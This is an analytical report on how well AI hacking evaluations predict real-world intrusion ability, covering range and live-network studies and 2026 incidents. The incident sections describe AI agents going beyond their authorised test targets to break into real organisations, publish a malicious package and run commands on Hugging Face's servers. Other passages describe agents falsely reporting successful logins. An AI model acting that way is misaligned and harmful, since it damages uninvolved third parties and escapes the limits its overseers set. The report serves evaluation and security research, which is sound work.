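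The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, could work for much longer. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and sends other models, called sub-agents, to investigate particular machines. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Whenever the supervising model marks the work as finished, the system summarises its progress and starts a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other rotated several supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

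Lin and colleagues rated how hard each valid finding was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), and added a weight for its severity (W), from 1 for a minor piece of information to 8 for a critical flaw. The points for a finding were

D + E + W if the participant exploited it

D − 0.2E + W if the participant only confirmed that it was there

For example, a default administrator password on a Dell server had D = 3, E = 3 and W = 8, so exploiting it earned 14 points.

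| Participant | Valid findings | Valid share of submissions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

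The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but this depends partly on the scoring formula. By number of valid findings, it came third, behind two people who each had 13. However, the published scores imply that one of those two demonstrated an attack for at most three of the 13. Most of that person's other reports pointed out old software with known flaws. The scores also imply that ARTEMIS confirmed at least two of its nine findings without demonstrating an attack.

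Two other details affect the comparison with people. The highest-scoring professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the prepared computer. The researchers also say they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the best professionals had worked. If that version was one of the two in the results, it benefited from that professional's experience on the same network.

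### What ARTEMIS found

Judging by their titles, 13 of the 15 valid findings from the two versions of ARTEMIS were default passwords or careless settings, not the kind of software vulnerabilities common in benchmarks. They included a directory server that let anyone list its accounts, a shared folder where an intruder could plant a backdoor, the controls for a set of Philips Hue lights, and an open file server that, according to ARTEMIS, was already hosting malware. The other two were outdated remote-login software and a flaw in the servers that translate machine names into addresses.

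On a network this large, ARTEMIS benefited from being able to investigate several leads at once. When it found a lead, it could send a sub-agent immediately while the rest of its work continued, and it had up to eight sub-agents running at a time. One of the best professionals, by contrast, noticed a directory server early on, made a note to look at it later, and never did. This advantage would probably be smaller on a range of 20 machines, where there are fewer promising leads to forget.

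The age of the machines also helped ARTEMIS. Both versions got into the old remote-management server described earlier. Six of the ten professionals found the same weakness in a newer Dell server, whose login page their browsers could open.

The opposite happened with TinyPilot, a device that lets people control a computer through a web page. Eight of the ten professionals found they could use it to take over a Windows machine without a password. ARTEMIS couldn't easily use a page designed for a mouse and screen, so it searched online for flaws in the TinyPilot software. The GPT-5 version then reported two minor problems with the device's web settings and moved on. A tester who builds a range for command-line agents might leave out such a target, and the agents would then score higher.

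### Hints and false reports

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-5 version again on four that professionals had found:

- a mail server that would send messages in anybody's name
- a university web page that passed visitors' text to its database as commands
- a page where someone could store code that would run in other people's browsers
- the open TinyPilot connection

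For each weakness, the researchers tried five levels of help and allowed ARTEMIS up to two hours per level. It found three of the four weaknesses with the most detailed hints and two with medium or low hints. It found none when given only general information, and one when told only which machine to examine. Because it found every weakness at least once, it was capable of exploiting all four, and the researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising them.

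ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each hint level, so chance played a large part in the results. According to the paper's table, it found the TinyPilot weakness with medium hints and with the least help, when it was given only the machine, but not with high hints. (The paper's text lists medium and high hints as the successes instead.) When it missed the intended weakness, it had often found something less serious on the same machine and stopped looking. A test with one planted weakness per machine would not reveal this behavior, because there would be nothing else to find.

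ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 (97%) were valid, compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS tried default passwords and reported that it had logged in because it received the code that web servers send after a successful request, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. This mistake wouldn't have counted as a success on a range where the agent must retrieve a secret text, but on a live network somebody has to check each claim.

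The models in the study are now old, and the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the earlier rate, the length would grow almost sevenfold in 13 months. The estimate is based on self-contained test tasks, so we can't use it to calculate how much better a current model would do on the university's network, but the 2025 results probably understate how well it would do.

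### Counting findings where there is an answer key

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde and colleagues also scored agents on valid findings, but on targets whose weaknesses they had listed in advance. The targets were three web applications that other people had deliberately made vulnerable, and none was live, despite the paper's title. Two are practice applications, vuln-bank and paygoat, with 60 and 28 listed weaknesses.

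The third application, xben-090, came from a benchmark in which an agent succeeds by retrieving a single piece of secret text, but security researchers listed 20 weaknesses in the application. Conde and colleagues point out that even simple challenges can contain weaknesses their makers didn't intend, so some of the 20 may not have been planted.

The researchers ran two penetration-testing agents, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of these nine combinations attacked each application three times, given only its web address, for 81 runs in total. A language model compared the agents' reports with the 108 listed weaknesses. When tested on 50 findings that experts had already judged, the model made about one mistake.

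No combination of agent and model found all the listed weaknesses in a single run. Claude Code had the best overall balance, and about 81% of its reports were correct. With the same model, about 95% of Strix's reports were correct, but it found fewer weaknesses. The better version of ARTEMIS had a rate similar to Claude Code's, at 82%, but the models and targets differed too much for a useful comparison.

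Repeated runs helped some agents much more than others. When the researchers combined three runs of Strix using Sonnet 4.6, the share of weaknesses found nearly doubled, and most of its reports were still correct. PentAGI, using the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its combined result was worse than its single-run average on two of the three applications. On a live network, both agents would have produced more reports, and someone would have had to check them all to discover the difference.

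Conde and colleagues built the answer key from weaknesses that the applications' makers had disclosed, then added others through repeated experiments and their own analysis. If those experiments used agents like the ones being tested, the list may favour weaknesses that agents tend to find, and the measured share of weaknesses found would be too high.

### Newer models on weaknesses nobody planted

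In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise in which staff used several recent models to attack a staging copy of their own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data or users. The agent began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

The models found several serious weaknesses that the staff hadn't known about. The most important was a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. An agent had to combine five steps to exploit it, but could then reach other researchers' work without any action on their part. One model found this path for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

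AISI compares the skills involved to those its ranges test, and the result shows that at least one recent model can also use them on a chain of weaknesses that nobody planted. AISI doesn't name the models. The result also doesn't give a success rate, because AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed and nobody knows how many other chains the platform contained.

The exercise also suggests that an attacker's odds depend considerably on which alarm system the organisation uses, a factor that passive ranges leave out. A basic commercial system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did, while a more advanced one flagged some of its behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

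When the models only read the source code, they often raised false alarms. They labelled many problems as serious that an experienced engineer judged minor or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the system already prevented the attack. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar mix in public code from nine UK government organisations. AI tools produced 407 findings for £13,000. Some were critical and previously unknown, but other safeguards already covered some of the rest. Both code reviews suggest that agents need to understand the system around a weakness, which testers often simplify when they plant one, though neither review tested intrusion.

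Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has published more systematic figures. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it worked with OpenAI, the model's developer, to compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests, FrontierCyber, sets goals such as running commands on a current, off-the-shelf product, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals (38%) and Sol achieved 34 (15%).

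Irregular grouped the goals by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Sol achieved 14% of the easy goals, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra achieved 63%, 30% and 39%. A tester who plants a weakness has usually worked through the attack, and so has a fair idea of how hard it is. Without a planted weakness, the tester has to guess, and some goals may be impossible.

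The two models were also compared in more structured tests. On Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. On short network-attack tasks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%, so these tasks alone would have concealed most of the difference between them. Passive ranges do not test evasion, which means avoiding defences, and the newer model barely improved on it, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%.

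### The same agents in both settings

None of these studies ran a model on both a built network range and a live network with the same starting access, tools, time limit and scoring. For FrontierCyber, Irregular tested the same models on targets with and without planted flaws, but those targets were individual products. Irregular also doesn't explain how the weaknesses in its multi-stage scenarios arose.

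Lin and colleagues provide the closest comparison involving a live network, with results for two agents, ARTEMIS and CyAgent, on a university network and on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. Results on the built tasks gave almost no indication of how much better ARTEMIS would do on a large network. Lin and colleagues hadn't expected ARTEMIS to do much better than CyAgent on Cybench, because its strengths are in planning and sustained work, and a single-machine puzzle requires little of either.

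The models' ranking also changed. With CyAgent, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, where Sonnet solved 35% of tasks, but Sonnet scored slightly higher on the live network, 23.6 to 19.4. Each model ran only once on the network and made four valid findings, so the reversal could easily be luck. Cybench also isn't a network range, and it measures the share of tasks solved, while the live test gave points for findings. These results are a reason to doubt rankings from built tasks, but they don't show how far off an absolute score is.

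| Test | Origin of the weaknesses | Can testers calculate the share missed? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Planted | Yes, for steps on the intended path | One layout, no defenders, access provided |
| Conde and colleagues | Mostly planted | Yes, if the list is complete | Three web applications, no wider network |
| Lin and colleagues | Naturally occurring | No | One network, one run per agent, supervision |
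| AISI's cloud exercise | Naturally occurring | No | One platform, unnamed models, no success rate |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Naturally occurring | No, only the share of goals not achieved | Individual products, some goals perhaps impossible |

A large share of the weaknesses on the university network could have gone undetected. The professionals' 69 valid reports covered 49 different weaknesses. The TinyPilot and Dell weaknesses account for about 14 of those reports, which leaves 55 reports for the other 47 weaknesses. So at least 39 of the 49 weaknesses, or about 80%, had only one finder, and ten more professionals would probably have found many others.

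Supervision on the live network could have raised or lowered the scores. The IT staff let some normally blocked actions through, which made intrusion easier. But the rules prohibited phishing and anything likely to disrupt services, both of which a real attacker could use. Telling agents to avoid disruptive attacks may also have made them more cautious in general.

The university network is also a single sample, however many machines it has. One IT department ran all of it under the same rules, so its weaknesses had common causes. A single decision to leave a default password on a type of server could create the same opening in several places. An agent that did well there might do badly in a company that relies on Windows and cloud services. A model's ten attempts at The Last Ones also test it on only one network.

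A study could separate the effect of planting weaknesses from the effect of live conditions by running the same agent in three places: a live network, an exact replica of it, and a range with planted weaknesses of the same types in the same proportions. Differences in results between the live network and the replica would come from users, defenders and supervision, while those between the replica and the range would come from planting. Researchers would have to repeat the study in several organisations to learn how large either effect usually is.

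## Reports of AI agents breaking into systems nobody had prepared

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. In most cases the testers had intended the agents to attack simulated targets, but the agents could reach the internet. Nobody had planted weaknesses in the organisations' systems or checked that they were vulnerable, so the incidents are evidence about naturally occurring weaknesses. To compare them with range tests, we need to know what kind of weakness each agent used, whether that weakness was already public, how many targets the agent tried, how many it entered, and what stopped it from entering the others. The companies have published only some of this information.

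### Four incidents with Claude

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins that the company found by searching 141,006 test runs. Claude had been working on capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. According to Anthropic, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and *endpoints* (addresses where a program accepts requests) that didn't require a login, and found no complex vulnerabilities.

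In one task, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another task, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's web application through a developer page that displayed login details and through *SQL injection*, which makes a database run a visitor's text as commands.

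In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked login details that also worked on the vendor's live database, and Mythos 5 used them to get in.

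Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password stored on another organisation's system and used it to gain administrator access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these.

### Gemini, Meta and AISI

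Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model guessed a password at one company and entered the other systems with login details it found in public online repositories. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that neither Google nor Irregular, which ran the test, identified the companies or the version of Gemini.

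Some of the Claude and Gemini incidents may involve the same company. Irregular built both sets of tests, and both included a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, possibly in the same task. Adding the Claude and Gemini figures together could therefore overstate how many organisations had weaknesses that an agent could exploit.

Much less is known about Meta's incident. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Meta's statement that its AI neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. A guessed password would fit that description, but the statement as reported doesn't identify the weakness or the number of targets.

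AISI's incident is similarly hard to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Unauthorised actions don't necessarily include a break-in, so this incident isn't a clear example of an exploited weakness.

### Hugging Face

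The most extensive of these intrusions was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on a hacking test in July thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They began with users' login details exposed on the internet, including 14 sets in one public dataset.

The agents then exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face identified two flaws that let the agents run commands. OpenAI says the agents discovered vulnerabilities there, which suggests that the flaws weren't already public.

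Once inside, the agents relied heavily on further login details and excessive permissions. They ran commands on 41 production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of taking control of the first worker, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. They also used other organisations' systems, including an application that didn't require a login.

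OpenAI's research network had weaknesses that nobody had planted either. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program for storing software packages. They also adapted a public exploit for a recently disclosed Linux vulnerability, the clearest example of a one-day in these incidents.

### Unintended access and deliberate attacks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases on real websites. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the server belonged to a university and that Claude was trying to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error. In two other cases, Claude reached data using access tokens that a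 government website gave to every visitor.

These cases suggest that an agent may come across a usable weakness while doing other work. But Anthropic found them among a very large number of transcripts, so they don't show how often that happens.

AI agents have also been used in deliberate attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, much as ARTEMIS claimed a successful login on the university network.

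The count of about 30 targets is unusually informative, but it doesn't give a success rate for an agent working alone, because people chose the organisations and approved important steps. If they chose valuable organisations with good security, an agent might have succeeded more often against ordinary ones.

California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* describes a planned attack in which criminals used AI to find a flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password bypass multi-factor authentication. Google didn't disclose the intended targets. The attack was thwarted, so the case shows that AI helped find a naturally occurring weakness, but not that anyone broke in through it.

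The table compares the main incidents. "Not reported" means that the published accounts cited here don't give the information.

| Agent or campaign | Kind of weakness | Already public? | Targets tried and entered | What stopped or ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stored password | Not reported | One organisation entered, number tried not reported | Computing budget ran out |
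| Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic weaknesses | Not reported | One company entered, attacked in four runs | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Scanner that exposed working login details | Not reported | 15 systems installed the package, one vendor's database entered | Session ran out of time |
| Anthropic research model | Login details on an exposed page, SQL injection | Not reported | About 9,000 scanned, one company's application entered | Model stopped itself |
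| Gemini | Guessed password, exposed login details | Login details were public in two cases | Three companies entered, number tried not reported | Model stopped itself, according to Google |
| Meta's model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Exposed login details, data-processing flaws, excessive permissions | Login details were public, flaws probably weren't | Hugging Face and some outside accounts or applications entered, failures not counted | Hugging Face refused some requests and replaced some login details |
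| GTG-1002 | Not reported for each target | Not reported | About 30 tried, a small number entered | Anthropic closed the accounts |

### What stopped the agents

Technical defences sometimes limited an agent's access. At Hugging Face, one agent using GPT-5.6 obtained a production machine's login details, but the system denied its requests for a wider list of machines and for stored secrets. An organisation can therefore have an exploitable weakness and still limit what an intruder gains from it. A test that ended as soon as the agent ran its first command would not measure how well the defences did this.

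Other defences only slowed the agents down. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI and spent a large part of its run trying to get one. It published its package only after about 1,400 actions. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but by then the scanner had leaked the login details.

In several cases, the attack ended for reasons unrelated to the target's security. The early version of Opus 4.6 ran out of computing budget. Anthropic's research model stopped after recognising a real company, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run many times from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It may therefore have been able to enter more companies than the one it did.

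The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions, and in this respect they resembled passive ranges. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### Comparing these weaknesses with planted ones

Most of the weaknesses in these incidents, such as weak passwords, excessive permissions and SQL injection, also appear in purpose-built tests. The university server had a script that returned any file a visitor requested, much like the small web pages Gioacchini and colleagues built for AutoPenBench. The types of weakness the testers chose were therefore not especially unrealistic.

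The login details were often in less predictable places. Gemini found some in public repositories, and OpenAI's agents found others in a public dataset. A range cut off from the internet can't include this kind of search unless its builder creates outside websites and puts login details on them. If the builder gives the agent the password, the test leaves out the work of finding it and recognising where it might be useful.

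The agents in AgentCyberRange missed the password stored in a wiki, but the incidents show that some agents find and use stored login details. The incidents don't show how reliably agents do this, because when an agent overlooks a password, there is usually no incident to report.

Published software flaws play a smaller part in these incidents than in many benchmarks. Apart from the one involving the Linux flaw in OpenAI's network, none clearly depended on an unpatched program with a CVE. But intruders often exploit such flaws in the breaches that Verizon studies, and an agent may have had no reason to try one if a password worked first.

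Several attacks also depended on connections between organisations. Mythos 5 got into a security vendor because the vendor's scanner ran an unfamiliar package while holding working login details. OpenAI's agents used one organisation's application to help attack another. The range tests described earlier mostly treat the target network as isolated, so they would miss weaknesses that these connections create.

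### Why there is no success rate

The success rate in the Claude incidents varies widely with how it is counted. The first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The research model entered one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets. One vendor's database was breached after 15 systems installed the Mythos 5 package. Opus 4.7 took data from the company with the shared name in all four reported runs that attacked it.

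None of these figures measures how likely an agent is to break into a typical organisation. Agents probably never attacked a real system in most of the 141,006 runs, even though they could have reached the internet. The agent may have examined most of the 9,000 scanned targets only briefly, so they can't be counted as 9,000 serious attempts. The 15 systems belonged to a group that deliberately installs suspicious packages. The four runs were all against one company, so they show that the attack could succeed repeatedly there but provide little evidence about other companies.

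The companies searched mainly for successful break-ins, and failures are harder to find. If an agent attacks a real company and fails, nobody is likely to disclose it as a security incident. Anthropic says that its larger search found nothing else of similar or worse severity, but that doesn't rule out many failed attempts. OpenAI mentions unsuccessful exploitation but gives no count.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). Negative results like this are rare and useful, but calculating a failure rate from this one would require knowing how many agents had internet access and tried to attack somebody.

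METR also reports that outside attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a naturally occurring weakness, an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. Organisations seldom publish failed attacks like this one, so collections of successful intrusions make exposed systems look more useful to intruders than they are.

The published incidents are also an incomplete record of successful break-ins. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, although Gemini's break-ins had happened in May. Google confirmed them only after a newspaper asked about them. Even a detailed investigation can be limited to a short period. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July in the Hugging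 Face case.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after the first OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that two reports in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Later reports make an isolated fault less likely, but the incidents aren't independent. Irregular's tests produced all four main Claude incidents and the three Gemini entries, so a single mistake in setting up tests may have caused many of them.

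Independent investigators could fill some of the gaps. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that METR could publish assessments of Anthropic's incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. A count of all the real systems the agents contacted, including those they failed to enter, would help measure ability more than further detail about the break-ins.

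### Do the incidents show that range results transfer?

On one reading, the incidents refute the claim that success on ranges doesn't transfer to real networks. The agents were often in the middle of a built test when they turned to a real organisation, and the same general skills worked there. The agents found login details, recognised exposed services and combined what they found, even though nobody had checked beforehand that a route existed.

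The agents may instead have found only the weakest real systems. Suppose one in every 1,000 systems has a weakness that an agent can exploit easily. An agent that checks 9,000 systems chosen at random has a 99.99% chance of finding at least one such weakness (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰), but its chance of getting into a single randomly chosen system is still only 0.1%. The research model could therefore have succeeded after scanning thousands of targets even if nearly all of them were too hard for it.

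That explanation fits the companies with shared names less well, because the agents didn't choose them for their poor security. But somebody still had to notice the break-ins and report them. If 20 tasks had accidentally used real companies' names and agents had broken into only one of those companies, the reports would describe only that break-in, and the success rate would appear to be 100% when it was actually 5%.

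The Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence that intrusion ability transfers to more demanding targets. The agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to their tasks, found flaws in its software and turned their initial access into control of many machines. This took much more than trying a default password, and Hugging Face is unlikely to have been just one of the weakest systems on the internet.

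But it isn't a typical company either, because it has to process datasets uploaded by strangers, which gives an attacker opportunities that many private networks don't. The agents also shared login details and tools across many runs, so the intrusion doesn't measure what one agent could do in one attempt. It shows that range-tested models can carry out a long attack on at least one substantial organisation that nobody had prepared, but not how many others would withstand the same effort.
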